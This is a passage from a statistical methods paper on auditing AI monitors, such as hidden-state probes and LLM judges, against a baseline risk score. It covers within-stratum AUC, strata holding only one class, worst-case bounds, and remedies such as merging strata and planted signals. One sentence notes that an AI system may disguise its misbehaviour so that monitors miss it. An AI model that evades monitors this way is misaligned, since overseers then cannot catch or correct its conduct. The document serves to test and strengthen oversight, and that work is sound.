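| Qwen3-14B | 316 | 0.836 | 0.012 (−0.003 to 0.028) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the judge adds most where the visible result is least informative. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a baseline with an AUC of 0.86 leaves less room for improvement than one with 0.65. The order of the two larger agents does not fit the pattern, although their gains are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence against it.

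Even among the 722 attempts, the estimate depends heavily on two of the seven projects, which supply 91% of the positives. Two others have none, and another has one in 295 attempts. The result also depends on the judge and the baseline. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters had overall gains of at most 0.023, with intervals that included zero. Adding simple counts of the agent's actions to the baseline, such as how many files it read, reduced the large judge's overall gain from 0.050 to 0.020.

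### Gains within strata and gains overall

Medical researchers have found the same gap between gains within strata and gains overall. Zhu, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Analyses within risk strata overestimate gain in discrimination*, describe two paradoxes in studies that add a new predictor, such as the calcium scan, to an existing risk score. The existing score discriminated less well within every risk stratum than in the whole population, but adding the new predictor improved discrimination more within every stratum. They attribute the bias mainly to using the same risk model both to define the strata and as the baseline for measuring improvement.

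The invented transcripts reproduce both paradoxes. The baseline's AUC is 0.973 overall but 0.5 within each mixed stratum. The monitor from the earlier weighting example has an average AUC of 0.665 over B to E when each pair has equal weight, 0.165 above the baseline. But only 3.1% of cross-class pairs lie within a stratum, so using the monitor only to break the baseline's ties raises the overall AUC by 0.031 × 0.165, or about 0.005.

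This gap would exist even if all six strata were mixed, so the one-class strata do not cause it. Stratifying removes, by design, most of the variation that lets the baseline rank cases, so almost any informative monitor looks good by comparison. The within-stratum gain validly measures what the monitor can do without the baseline, but it overestimates the improvement over all cases.

In their own review, the same research team, Bell and colleagues, dropped a planned analysis by risk stratum when they realised how biased this problem would make the estimates. They also excluded studies that reported results only for people in a restricted range of risk. In the remaining studies, adding the scan raised the C-index, the survival-data version of the AUC, by 0.036 on average (95% interval, 0.020 to 0.052), from starting values between 0.69 and 0.80.

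Clinical guidelines often recommend an extra test only for people in the middle of the risk scale, whom doctors cannot confidently treat or leave untreated. An operator who uses the monitor only in strata B to E does something similar. Paynter and Cook (2016), in *Adding tests to risk based guidelines*, used worked examples and simulations to show that evaluating a test only in that middle group can mislead. They recommend judging its benefit to the population across the full range of risk. For an operator, that means counting how many more positives the whole system catches and how many more reviews it requires, with the baseline handling A and F.

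### A null average that hides a signal

The opposite inference, that a monitor is redundant because it shows no signal in the mixed strata, seems safe when the estimate covers nearly all of the relevant data. Bulut studied a probe that reads a model's internal state a few tokens into its answer to a mathematics problem and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each problem is a stratum, because all attempts at it are equally difficult.

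After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849 (95% interval, 0.735 to 0.919) on a sample of eight attempts per problem. This was close to the 0.84 in an earlier study whose method Bulut was reconstructing. But a predictor that used no information from the attempt itself, only the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the problem, did much better on the same sample, with an AUC of 0.981.

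To control for difficulty, Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem. The model both succeeded and failed often enough on 22 problems to do this with reasonable precision, and the analysis used all 5,632 attempts at them. The probe's AUC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) with each problem weighted by its number of failures, and 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562) with each pair weighted equally. It was just as close to chance when the probe read the model's state at nine later points, up to token 512. The pooled AUC of 0.849 and the within-problem AUC of 0.496 come from different sets of attempts, but the drop is large enough to leave little doubt that the probe was mostly detecting which problems were hard.

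The 22 problems cover only 17% of the problems and 17% of the attempts, but 94% of the failures and 84% of the same-problem pairs. The other 106 problems must therefore have only about 140 failures among more than 27,000 attempts, a rate of roughly 0.5%. For an operator who wants to catch wrong answers, these 106 problems are the counterpart of stratum A, because the baseline would predict success on nearly all of them.

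In a later check, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems and tested it on held-out attempts. After four tokens, the average AUC was still near chance, but the probes for three problems did noticeably better.

| Problem | Failures in 256 attempts | AUC of its own probe | AUC of a probe trained on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 22 | 49 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
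| 13 | 17 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

Bulut looked at these problems only after seeing the main results, and the best of 22 AUCs will be high partly by luck. But when the labels were shuffled within problems, the highest AUC in repeated trials was between 0.53 and 0.76, so luck alone probably doesn't explain at least the first two. In those two problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently answered without working through the problem, and its internal state already differed at the fourth token. In problem 13, failures and successes were about equally long, so the difference must have had another cause.

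These three problems contain 84 of the 2,178 failures, or 3.9%, so their high AUCs raise the failure-weighted average by only about 0.013. Problems on which the model failed more than 200 times out of 256 had far more weight and showed no signal.

A stricter minimum count would have hidden the signal completely. If Bulut had required 50 failures per problem, all three would have dropped out, and no remaining problem would have had an AUC above 0.6 after four tokens. An auditor could then reasonably have called the probe redundant, even though it could identify the failures on some problems that the model usually solved.

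### Why neither pattern gives a rule

In the test-writing study, the judge was useful where the baseline left the most doubt, and there was nothing to find elsewhere. In Bulut's study, the probe worked on a few problems where failures were rare, but not where they were common. An auditor who used either study to predict the other would have expected the wrong pattern.

The studies differ partly in what they measured. Yan and colleagues reported how much the judge, which read a complete record, improved a combined prediction. Bulut reported how well the probe, which read the model's state at a single early point, ranked attempts at the same problem. But even with identical measures, the results could differ because a monitor's AUC at a given level of risk depends on how positives arise there.

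Some positives that the baseline misses may have a distinctive cause, as when a model skips its reasoning on an easy problem. A monitor might then detect them more easily than positives in the middle strata. The baseline may miss others because an AI system has disguised its misbehaviour, and the monitor may miss them for the same reason. Where the labelling rules exclude positives, as they did for 533 of the attempts to write a test, there are none for a monitor to detect.

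Labelling errors also matter more when positives are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the transcripts in a stratum are true positives and that reviewers wrongly label another 0.1% as positive. Half the labelled positives are then negatives. Even a monitor that separates true positives from negatives perfectly will rank the mislabelled ones no better than chance, so its measured AUC will be about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same error rate in stratum C, where 30% of cases are positive, would hardly change the measured AUC.

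A trend across the mixed strata is not a reliable guide to the rest either. In the running example, the AUC falls from 0.70 in B to 0.65 in C, but this gives little reason to expect a still higher AUC in A. Chance could easily account for a gap of 0.05, because for an uninformative monitor the difference between two strata of these sizes has a standard deviation of 0.08. More transcripts would make the trend in B to E clearer, but they could not show whether it continues into A.

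Bulut's problem 13 shows how badly a monitor can transfer. A probe trained on other problems had an AUC of 0.33 there, meaning it tended to rank failures and successes in the wrong order. The failures were still detectable, since a probe trained on attempts at that problem reached 0.78.

### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about how the strata are related, the auditor still knows that an AUC cannot be below 0 or above 1. This is enough to put limits on the average over all strata. If c is the share of the total weight that lies in the mixed strata, then

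average over all strata = c × average over mixed strata + (1 − c) × average over unseen strata

Setting the unseen average to 0 gives the lower bound, c × (mixed average), and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, c × (mixed average) + (1 − c). The bounds are 1 − c apart.

In the running example with weighting by positives, B to E hold 280 of the 430 positives, so c is 0.651. The average over these strata is 0.693, and the bounds are 0.45 and 0.80. With weighting by cases, c is 0.425 and the average is 0.686, so the bounds are 0.29 and 0.87. Whenever coverage is below 50%, the lower bound is below 0.5, however good the monitor is in the mixed strata. The bounds can be informative when coverage is higher. For example, a monitor with an AUC of 0.9 in each mixed stratum has bounds of 0.59 and 0.93 when the auditor weights by positives, so it must be better than chance on average.

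Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use the same reasoning for medical treatments. They estimate the effect among patients who could plausibly have received either treatment (the overlap region) and let the outcomes they cannot estimate among the rest take any possible value. When the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the width of their bounds is the share of patients outside the overlap region. They argue that researchers with bounded outcomes therefore need not trim the sample and give up on the average effect for everyone.

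The method generalises bounds that Manski and Robins derived around 1990 for studies in which unmeasured differences between the groups could distort the comparison. Those bounds always include an effect of zero. Susmann and colleagues assume that the researchers have measured all the relevant differences, so they use worst-case values only where overlap fails. Their bounds can exclude zero when the part of the population without overlap is small compared with the effect elsewhere.

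They also let researchers choose how extreme a propensity score must be before they stop trusting the data. A stricter cutoff removes noisy estimates but widens the bounds. An auditor has the same choice with stratum E, which has only five negatives. If the auditor weights by positives, treating E as unseen widens the bounds from 0.45–0.80 to 0.27–0.84. E's noise contributes a standard deviation of only about 0.03 to the average over all six strata, so removing it would not justify the wider bounds. If the auditor weights by cases, E has 5% of the weight, and discarding it would widen the bounds by only 0.05.

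Worst-case bounds allow for what is unknown about A and F, but they treat the AUCs in B to E as exact. For an uninformative monitor, the mixed average weighted by positives has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which becomes 0.033 when multiplied by 0.651. If the auditor adds about twice this on each side as a rough allowance for sampling error, the range of 0.45 to 0.80 widens to about 0.39 to 0.86.

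These bounds make sense only if both classes exist at every level of risk in the population. If positives can occur in A but none turned up, the monitor has a true AUC there, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the labelling rules make positives impossible in A, there is no true AUC for the bounds to contain. The auditor should then remove A from the target, which leaves 1,000 transcripts in B to F. With weighting by cases, the bounds over these five strata are 0.58 and 0.73, much narrower than the original 0.29 and 0.87. If negatives are also impossible in F, the average of 0.686 over B to E covers the whole target and needs no bounds.

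This condition is stricter than the one for treatments. In the framework that Susmann and colleagues use, every patient has a well-defined, though possibly unknown, outcome under each treatment, even a treatment the patient could never have received. Their bounds therefore remain valid when overlap is impossible. A transcript has no corresponding version with the opposite label.

Bounds weighted by positives also provide very little information about stratum A, which has no weight in them. If the auditor allowed for three positives among the 1,000 transcripts in A, in line with the 0.3% limit, the bounds would change by less than 0.005. Yet those three would correspond to the 1,500 missed positives among 500,000 deployed transcripts. An operator who mainly wants to catch such cases needs the bounds for A alone, which are 0 and 1.

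### Narrower bounds from assumptions

The auditor can narrow the range only by assuming something about the unseen strata. The table shows how several assumptions affect the average over all six strata, provided that both classes can occur in A and F.

| Assumed AUC in the unseen strata | Weighted by positives | Weighted by cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.87 |
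| At least 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| From 0.62 to 0.80, as in the mixed strata | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Equal to the mixed average | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Bulut's transferred probe did worse than chance on problem 13, so even the seemingly modest assumption that a monitor never does so can fail. That assumption alone raises the lower bound above 0.5 for both weightings. The assumption that unseen strata fall within the range of the tested ones would also have failed in Bulut's data if the minimum had been 50 failures, because the three problems this would have excluded had higher AUCs than all the others.

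A more flexible assumption is that performance changes gradually with risk, so performance in a tested stratum limits how different it can be in a nearby untested one. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses such assumptions to evaluate a new decision rule on data collected under an old rule that never took some of the new rule's actions. The smoothness assumptions generalise Manski's requirement that the outcome lie within fixed limits, and the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* criticises this method for relying heavily on how well a model fits the overlap region, because the method extrapolates from that model to cases outside the region.

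The sensitivity approach tries a range of smoothness assumptions instead of committing to one. It uses ordinary estimates in the overlap region and assumes that, outside it, the outcome cannot change by more than L for each unit of distance between cases. For a given L, researchers calculate an interval that covers the worst case the assumption allows. They increase L until the interval no longer supports the original conclusion, then judge whether that value is plausible by looking at how steeply the outcome changes in the overlap region.

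One test used data from a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work. Randomisation made the trial's estimate of the bonus's effect reliable. Resampling 539 participants then produced artificial data sets with little overlap. As overlap got worse, the intervals from trimmed data missed the trial's estimate. The sensitivity interval for people outside the overlap region contained their true effect, even when L was only the 80th percentile of the slopes measured inside the region. In a separate simulation, the 80th percentile was too low and L had to be about the 95th, so an auditor can't safely use the same percentile everywhere.

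The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of L. In the running example, the steepest change in AUC between neighbouring strata is from 0.62 in D to 0.80 in E. The risk is 70% in D and 95% in E, so the slope is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 per unit of risk. Suppose the risk in F is 99.9%, which is 0.049 above E's. If the slope can be no steeper than 0.72, the AUC in F must be within 0.035 of E's, between 0.76 and 0.84. The average AUC weighted by positives is then between 0.72 and 0.74.

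The auditor could equally measure distance in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression works. D and E are then 2.10 units apart and the steepest slope is 0.18 / 2.10 = 0.086, but F is 3.96 units beyond E. The AUC in F can then be anywhere from 0.46 to 1, and the average anywhere from 0.61 to 0.80. Both calculations use the same data and the same rule for choosing L, and nothing in the audit shows which scale is right. Both also depend on E's AUC of 0.80, which is very noisy.

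An auditor can avoid choosing a scale by calculating how poor the monitor would have to be in the unseen strata for a particular claim to be false. One such claim is that the monitor is better than chance on average when strata are weighted by positives. An average AUC of 0.5 over all 430 positives requires a weighted total of 215, and the 280 positives in B to E contribute 194.1. The 150 positives in F would have to supply the other 20.9, so the claim is false only if the AUC in F is below 20.9 / 150 = 0.14. When strata are weighted by cases instead, the claim is false only if the average AUC over A and F is below 0.36. Both thresholds are below 0.5, so the monitor would have to perform worse than chance on average in the unseen strata, and much worse under the first weighting.

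A claim that one monitor is better than another can be much more fragile. The second monitor from the earlier example has an AUC of 0.68 in all four mixed strata, so the positives there contribute 190.4 to its total, only 3.7 less than they contribute to the first monitor's. If the second monitor's AUC in F exceeds the first's by more than 3.7 / 150, or about 0.025, the second monitor has the better average over all the positives.

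## Ways to regain coverage and what each costs

Worst-case bounds for stratum A run from 0 to 1. An auditor who needs to know more about A must change the strata, collect different data or ask a different question. Some of these remedies take little extra work, but each works for only some causes of one-class strata.

### Merging strata

The cheapest remedy is to join a one-class stratum to its neighbour. Joining A and B gives a stratum with 20 positives and 1,380 negatives, so the AUC exists again. But the baseline can now rank cases inside the stratum, because it gives every transcript in B a higher risk than every transcript in A. A redundant monitor that copies the original six strata gets the benefit of that ranking. All 20 positives come from B. They outscore the 1,000 negatives from A, which makes 20,000 correctly ordered pairs, and tie with the 380 negatives from B, which makes 7,600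 ties. The redundant monitor's AUC in the merged stratum is therefore

(20,000 + ½ × 7,600) / (20 × 1,380) = 23,800 / 27,600 = 0.86

Joining E and F has the same effect. The merged stratum has 245 positives and 5 negatives, and the redundant monitor's AUC there is 0.81. After both mergers, all 2,000 transcripts are in mixed strata, and the redundant monitor's AUC averages 0.691 when the auditor weights by positives. The informative monitor from the earlier weighting example averaged 0.693 over B to E, so an auditor would see almost no difference between the two.

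A merged stratum can contain cases with different baseline scores, so the auditor should report the baseline's own AUC inside each one. When all cases in a stratum have the same baseline score, that AUC is exactly 0.5. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses strata of this kind. Its baseline is the number of a model's six sampled answers that agree, and each number has its own stratum. Merging the questions with five and six agreeing answers would let the baseline rank cases within the merged stratum, and its AUC there would measure how well it does so.

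A monitor with a lower AUC than the baseline's 0.86 in the merged stratum may still be useful. Suppose a monitor has an AUC of 0.70 in B and gives the negatives in A the same distribution of scores as those in B. Its AUC in the merged stratum is also 0.70, well below the redundant monitor's. A fairer test is to use its scores to break the baseline's ties, which raises the AUC from 0.86 to 0.92. All of that gain comes from the 7,600 pairs within B. The merged stratum still has no positives from A, so we can't tell whether the monitor would detect one.

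Merging strata would greatly raise the scores of some real signals. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained classifiers to use a language model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether its answer was correct. They averaged the predictions over each benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy on it. When they trained on one easy and one hard benchmark, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.90 with true accuracy for eight of nine models. How well a classifier estimated benchmark accuracy was almost unrelated to how well it separated individual correct and incorrect answers, and some estimates stayed accurate when the individual predictions were close to chance. If an auditor merged an easy benchmark with a hard one, such a classifier would score well within the merged stratum because it could tell the benchmarks apart.

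Merging is reasonable when the auditor has cut the risk scale too finely. Suppose two neighbouring strata of equal size have risks of 1.9% and 2.1%, and one of them contains no positives by chance. Over repeated samples, a monitor that only reported which of the two strata each case came from would have an AUC of about 0.51 in the merged stratum, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Merging A and B would be much worse, because risk is at most about 0.3% in A and 5% in B.

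### Labelling more extreme cases

If stratum A contains positives, the auditor can look for them by labeling more cases. Finding m cases of a class that makes up a share p of a stratum takes about m/p labels. If positives make up 0.3% of stratum A, the upper limit, finding 30 would take about 10,000 labels. An uninformative monitor's AUC would then have a standard deviation of about 0.053, close to that in stratum D. In stratum F, where negatives could make up as much as 2%, finding 30 negatives would take about 1,500 labels.

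These budgets are optimistic. The number of positives varies between samples, and nearly half of samples of 10,000 would contain fewer than 30. For a 95% chance of reaching 30, the auditor needs about 13,200 labels. The true rate may also be far below its upper limit. If it is 0.1%, the auditor would need 30,000 labels on average, and if it is 0.01%, 300,000. If the labelling rules make positives impossible, no number of labels is enough, so the auditor should set a maximum in advance. Even 10,000 labels without a positive would lower the upper limit on the rate to about 0.03%.

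Labeling only the transcripts that the monitor scores highest saves labels but can inflate the AUC. Suppose the auditor labels the top 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts and counts the rest as negative. Every positive the auditor finds then outscores at least 9,000 supposed negatives, so the AUC will be at least 0.90 for any monitor, including one that assigns scores at random. The auditor can avoid this by choosing cases without using the monitor's score, or by labeling a random sample at each score level and weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

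*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) simulated audits of a model that was weak in some areas of chemistry. Audits that followed a fixed plan had little power to uncover the weakness, but a well-informed choice of cases could shrink the test suite.

If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of negatives as positive, 10,000 labels will include about ten false positives alongside the 30 real ones. A second reviewer can correct most of these errors by rereading only the 40 or so transcripts marked positive. The positives that reviewers miss have little effect on the AUC because they are so few among nearly 10,000 negatives.

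More labels are also needed as AI systems improve. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95.34% of one set of programming tasks at the first attempt, leaving so few failures that small changes in their ranking moved the AUROC disproportionately. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had the same problem when testing whether a probe could predict wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The first test used 600 problems and left 21 wrong answers for evaluation, below the preset minimum of 30. A second test with 2,000 problems left 85. Even then, the probe's gain over a simple baseline was 0.059, with an interval that included zero (−0.039 to 0.156).

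### Constructed counterexamples and matched pairs

Building cases can take less work than searching for them. If the baseline is response length and harmful responses are usually long, the auditor can instruct a model to produce short harmful responses and long harmless ones, so that both classes appear at every length. This works when the missing class is too rare to find, but not when the label's definition excludes it, as with the short looping responses in the study by De Negri and colleagues.

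Adding 30 constructed positives to stratum A makes positives far more common there than in deployment, but this does not distort the AUC, which does not depend on the proportion of positives. However, the constructed positives may differ in kind from natural ones, for example by being more blatant or sharing a writing style. If one model wrote all the short harmful responses and another wrote the harmless ones, a monitor could get a high AUC by recognising the author. Producing both classes with the same model and similar instructions removes that shortcut. The AUC is still measured on constructed cases, so applying it to deployment requires an argument that they resemble the cases that arise there.

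Medical researchers sometimes pair each patient with a healthy person who differs on a known risk factor, such as age. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* calls this anti-matching and warns that it biases the data in a known way, making a true biomarker's specificity look higher. An audit set containing only short harmful and long harmless responses would have a similar problem. Length would predict the label in reverse, so a monitor that used length sensibly alongside other evidence would look worse than it is in deployment. Comparing cases of the same length avoids this but requires both classes at each length.

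Matching pairs existing positives with existing negatives from the same stratum, so the auditor collects no new cases. In the running example, this gives 20 pairs in B, 60 in C, 45 in D and 5 in E if no negative appears twice. Those 130 pairs use 30% of the positives. F contributes no pairs because it has no negatives, so matching alone can't fill a one-class stratum. Matching helps mainly when an expensive monitor or slow labelling limits how many cases the auditor can process.

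Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that matching is often the most efficient way to choose cases using background characteristics, but that it "greatly complicates" estimating incremental value, meaning how much a marker adds to the characteristics used for matching. In the running example, matching gives positives and negatives the same distribution over the strata, so the baseline's AUC is exactly 0.5. A monitor whose scores depend only on the label, with an AUC of 0.68, then seems to add 0.18 to the baseline's AUC. But among all 2,000 transcripts, using the monitor to break the baseline's ties adds only about 0.006.

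Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured this distortion in simulated data and in a study of critically ill patients. Matched designs underestimated a biomarker's performance on its own and overestimated its added value by a factor of two to ten. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. Their correction requires data on the matching factors from the wider population. An auditor can usually get the equivalent by scoring unlabelled transcripts with the baseline.

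In simulations reported in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013), matching made most measures of added value more precise but could make some less precise. It helped less when each patient had several controls.

### Several outputs from one prompt

When the baseline measures how difficult or risky a prompt is, the auditor can run the same prompt many times and compare its good outputs with its bad ones, as Bulut did with mathematics problems. Kirin did this to test whether a probe detected something about the answer or only the difficulty of the question.

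The model was Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times, instead of once as in a standard model. The probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on a synthetic logic task, before the model had stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave its own tokens.

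Kirin then generated four answers to each of 1,164 new questions. Only 130 questions (11%) had both a correct and an incorrect answer that met the test's conditions. These questions supplied 237 pairs. Kirin had kept 73 of those pairs, from 43 questions, out of training. The baseline was a TF-IDF classifier given the same text as the probe.

| Same-question pairs | Questions | Pairs | Probe | Text classifier |
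|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic task, held-out pairs | 43 | 73 | 74% | 75% |
| Logic task, all pairs | 130 | 237 | 71% | 76% |
| School mathematics, all pairs | 93 | 253 | 53% | 45% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For the rows with all pairs, Kirin scored each answer with a version of the probe or classifier that had not trained on that answer's question. On the logic task, the probe was clearly better than chance (95% interval for the held-out pairs, 64% to 83%), so it did more than recognise hard questions, but counting words and short phrases worked about as well. In mathematics, the probe's interval was 45% to 61%, so it is unclear whether the probe had any signal.

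The probe may also have been responding to how soon the model would answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs on the logic task, the incorrect answer came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result.

Sampling from one prompt controls only for the prompt, since the responses can still differ in length or wording. Kirin's probe read a fixed number of tokens on each task, 48 in logic and 96 in mathematics, so input length could not improve its performance. A monitor that reads complete responses would also need to be evaluated within ranges of response length.

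Coverage is also low when a model is consistent. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 19% of problems would produce both right and wrong answers in four attempts. In Kirin's mathematics data, fewer than 5% did, because wrong answers clustered on the same problems. Extra samples help only where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Even then, a prompt with a 1% failure rate needs 69 samples for an even chance of seeing a failure.

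### A weaker baseline

Removing inputs from the baseline moves its predictions towards the middle of the risk scale, so more strata contain both classes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows how much coverage a coarse grouping can provide. It compared a probe with a language model judge at detecting three models' errors on mathematics problems, grouped by the data set's five difficulty levels. All 15 combinations of model and level contained both correct and incorrect answers, with error rates from 3.7% to 74.8%. The probe's AUROC was higher than the judge's in every combination, by 0.021 to 0.188. But difficulty still varies a lot within each of the five levels, and either detector could be using that variation.

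A monitor can pass a test against a weak baseline more easily. Suppose the auditor replaces the original baseline with one that can't distinguish A from B. The resulting strata are the same as after merging, and a monitor that merely copies the original baseline again has an AUC of 0.86 in the combined stratum. The monitor does add information to the weaker baseline, but the operator could have had that information without adding a monitor, by keeping the original baseline.

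Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how the choice of baseline changes a monitor's apparent value. They tested whether hidden states (a model's activations) help to predict errors on two cybersecurity tasks. Their baseline used the prompt, the answer, surface features of the text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. When they removed token probabilities and sample agreement, the gain from adding hidden states grew on both tasks, but the combined predictor, which used both the baseline and hidden states, got worse. They also added the full text of Llama's responses to the baseline for multiple-choice questions. The baseline's AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.769 while the combined predictor's barely changed, so the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The text could therefore provide about a third of the original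 gain.

Kirin's results changed even more. On the second set of logic questions, the probe added 0.153 to the AUROC of a baseline that used only token probabilities. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, the gain was 0.053 and its interval included zero. *Incremental value of a new risk predictor* (Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) shows the same dependence on the baseline for a blood test for deep vein thrombosis. It compares three ways of defining the existing model, each of which answered a different research question and gave the test a different incremental value.

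Leaving out an input does no harm in one case, when the input predicts the label but is unrelated to the monitor's score within each class. Stratifying on such an input would not change the monitor's AUC. The auditor can check that the input is unrelated to the score among negatives by comparing their scores across strata, but A has no positives to check. Researchers who estimate treatment effects can similarly leave out a characteristic that influences who gets the treatment but has no independent effect on the outcome. According to *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, including such a characteristic makes the estimate less precise and can increase bias if the study has missed a confounder.

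### Models of incremental value

The auditor can instead drop the strata and measure how much the monitor improves predictions over all cases. To do this, the auditor fits one model that predicts the label from the baseline and another that uses both the baseline and the monitor, then compares their out-of-fold predictions. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* stresses that the old model should be compared with the combination, because the new marker's performance on its own does not show what it adds. One-class strata cause no error here because the full data set contains both classes.

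The change in AUC measures how much the ranking improves, and the change in log loss measures how much the predicted probabilities improve. Log loss is the average of −ln(q) over the cases, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so lower is better. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows that the drop in log loss when a probe's input is added to the baseline estimates the new information that this type of predictor can use.

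To see both in the running example, suppose a monitor has normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.68 in each mixed stratum, and that the combined model has the correct form.

| Cases | Baseline AUC | Gain in AUC | Baseline log loss | Fall in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.973 | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.010 |
| The 850 in B to E | 0.888 | 0.025 | 0.368 | 0.024 |

The same monitor looks much less useful over all the transcripts because the baseline already determines the labels in A and F. Both models predict those 1,150 transcripts perfectly, so including them reduces the fall in log loss to 42.5% (850/2,000) of its value in B to E. The AUC gain shrinks further, because only 24% of cross-class pairs have both transcripts in B to E, and the baseline ranks the rest correctly.

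Li and colleagues' results show a similar contrast between tasks. For the model Qwen, when the task was to spot invented catalogue identifiers, hidden states added 0.0016 to a baseline AUROC of 0.989. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.0289 to a baseline of 0.820. The second gain is 18 times the first, but as shares of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, the gains are similar, at 14% and 16%.

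*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes dividing a gain by the available headroom in roughly this way. In the running example, this removes the dilution, because the AUC gain is 22% of the headroom in both rows of the table. The paper's ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input, which is lower than a perfect score and which an auditor rarely knows. Dividing by a very small headroom also magnifies noise, so the original gain should appear beside the ratio.

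AUC and log loss can give different impressions of the same marker. *Signed Total Hip–Femoral Neck T-Score Discordance and Prevalent Proximal Femur Fracture* added the difference between two bone-density scores to a model with 13 other variables. The model's fit clearly improved (likelihood-ratio test, p < 0.001), but its AUC rose by only 0.005. The new variable therefore carries some information but hardly changes the ranking of patients.

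Like any regression on all the cases, an incremental-value model estimates the monitor's effect from the mixed strata and applies that estimate to A and F. If the auditor allows a separate effect in each stratum, the data provide no estimate for A or F. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, met this problem when comparing how often a probe missed different kinds of failed reasoning. One kind, by definition, had almost no chance of success from the start, and another had a higher chance. Because the two kinds never overlapped in their initial chance of success, the researchers reported the miss rates without controlling for it. A regression would have returned an adjusted difference, but it would have come from the form of the equation rather than from the data.

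Log loss heavily penalizes wrong predictions near 0 or 1. Suppose the baseline gives a transcript in A a risk of 0.1%, a low monitor score reduces the prediction to 0.01%, and the transcript turns out to be positive. The log loss for that transcript rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. The monitor's total improvement over the 2,000 transcripts is about 20.5, so nine such positives would cancel it. A model that predicts a risk of exactly zero in A would have infinite log loss after a single positive there.

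### Planting a signal of known strength

If an audit finds no gain, the monitor may be redundant or the audit may be too weak to detect what the monitor adds. The auditor can distinguish these by testing artificial monitors of known strength. For example, the auditor can give each case a random score and add a fixed amount d to the score of every positive. The auditor then runs the whole analysis on these scores many times for each of several values of d, and finds the smallest value that the analysis usually detects. Yan and colleagues used synthetic signals in their study of agents that write software tests.

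Roughly, a two-sided 5% test detects an effect in 80% of samples when the effect is about 2.8 standard deviations. In the running example, the average within-stratum AUC of an uninformative monitor has a standard deviation of 0.029 with Mantel–Haenszel weights, so the audit can reliably detect an average of about 0.58. With weighting by positives, the standard deviation is 0.050 and the threshold rises to about 0.64, so a null result would not rule out an AUC of 0.60.

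Studies that plant effects of known size in their data often find that their tests are less sensitive than they might seem. *SignalAudit-QD* (2026) tested whether outside data improved forecasts of AI-related search queries and found almost no effect. It also failed to detect planted effects of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the study's scale, and only an effect of 2 was clear. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, found that its method needed a planted strength of about 1.5 for 80% power, and argues that any null result should be reported with this limit. A power calculation can also provide such a limit. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports six comparisons of AI agents with differences close to zero, but none could reliably detect an effect smaller than 17 percentage points.

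An auditor can also construct the opposite case by shuffling the monitor's scores among the cases in each original stratum. The shuffled scores keep their relationship with the baseline but contain no further information about the label. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used a similar placebo when testing whether 15 measurements of a partly trained network could identify other networks that would respond alike to further training. The measurements seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but when Truong shuffled the part of them that simpler measures could not explain, 30% of the placebo runs did at least as well. Shuffling would reveal the leak in merged strata, because the redundant monitor would still have an AUC of 0.86 afterward.

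The check covers only the kind of signal the auditor plants. A monitor that works on a few unusual cases might go undetected even if the audit easily finds a small shift in every positive's score. Truong likewise limits the conclusion from planted signals to signals of the same linear type. In stratum A, a planted signal of any strength has no effect because there are no positives to receive it.

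### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbouring strata | The auditor cut the risk scale too finely | The baseline can rank cases inside the merged stratum |
| Label more extreme cases | The missing class occurs but is absent by chance | About m/p labels for m cases of the rarer class |
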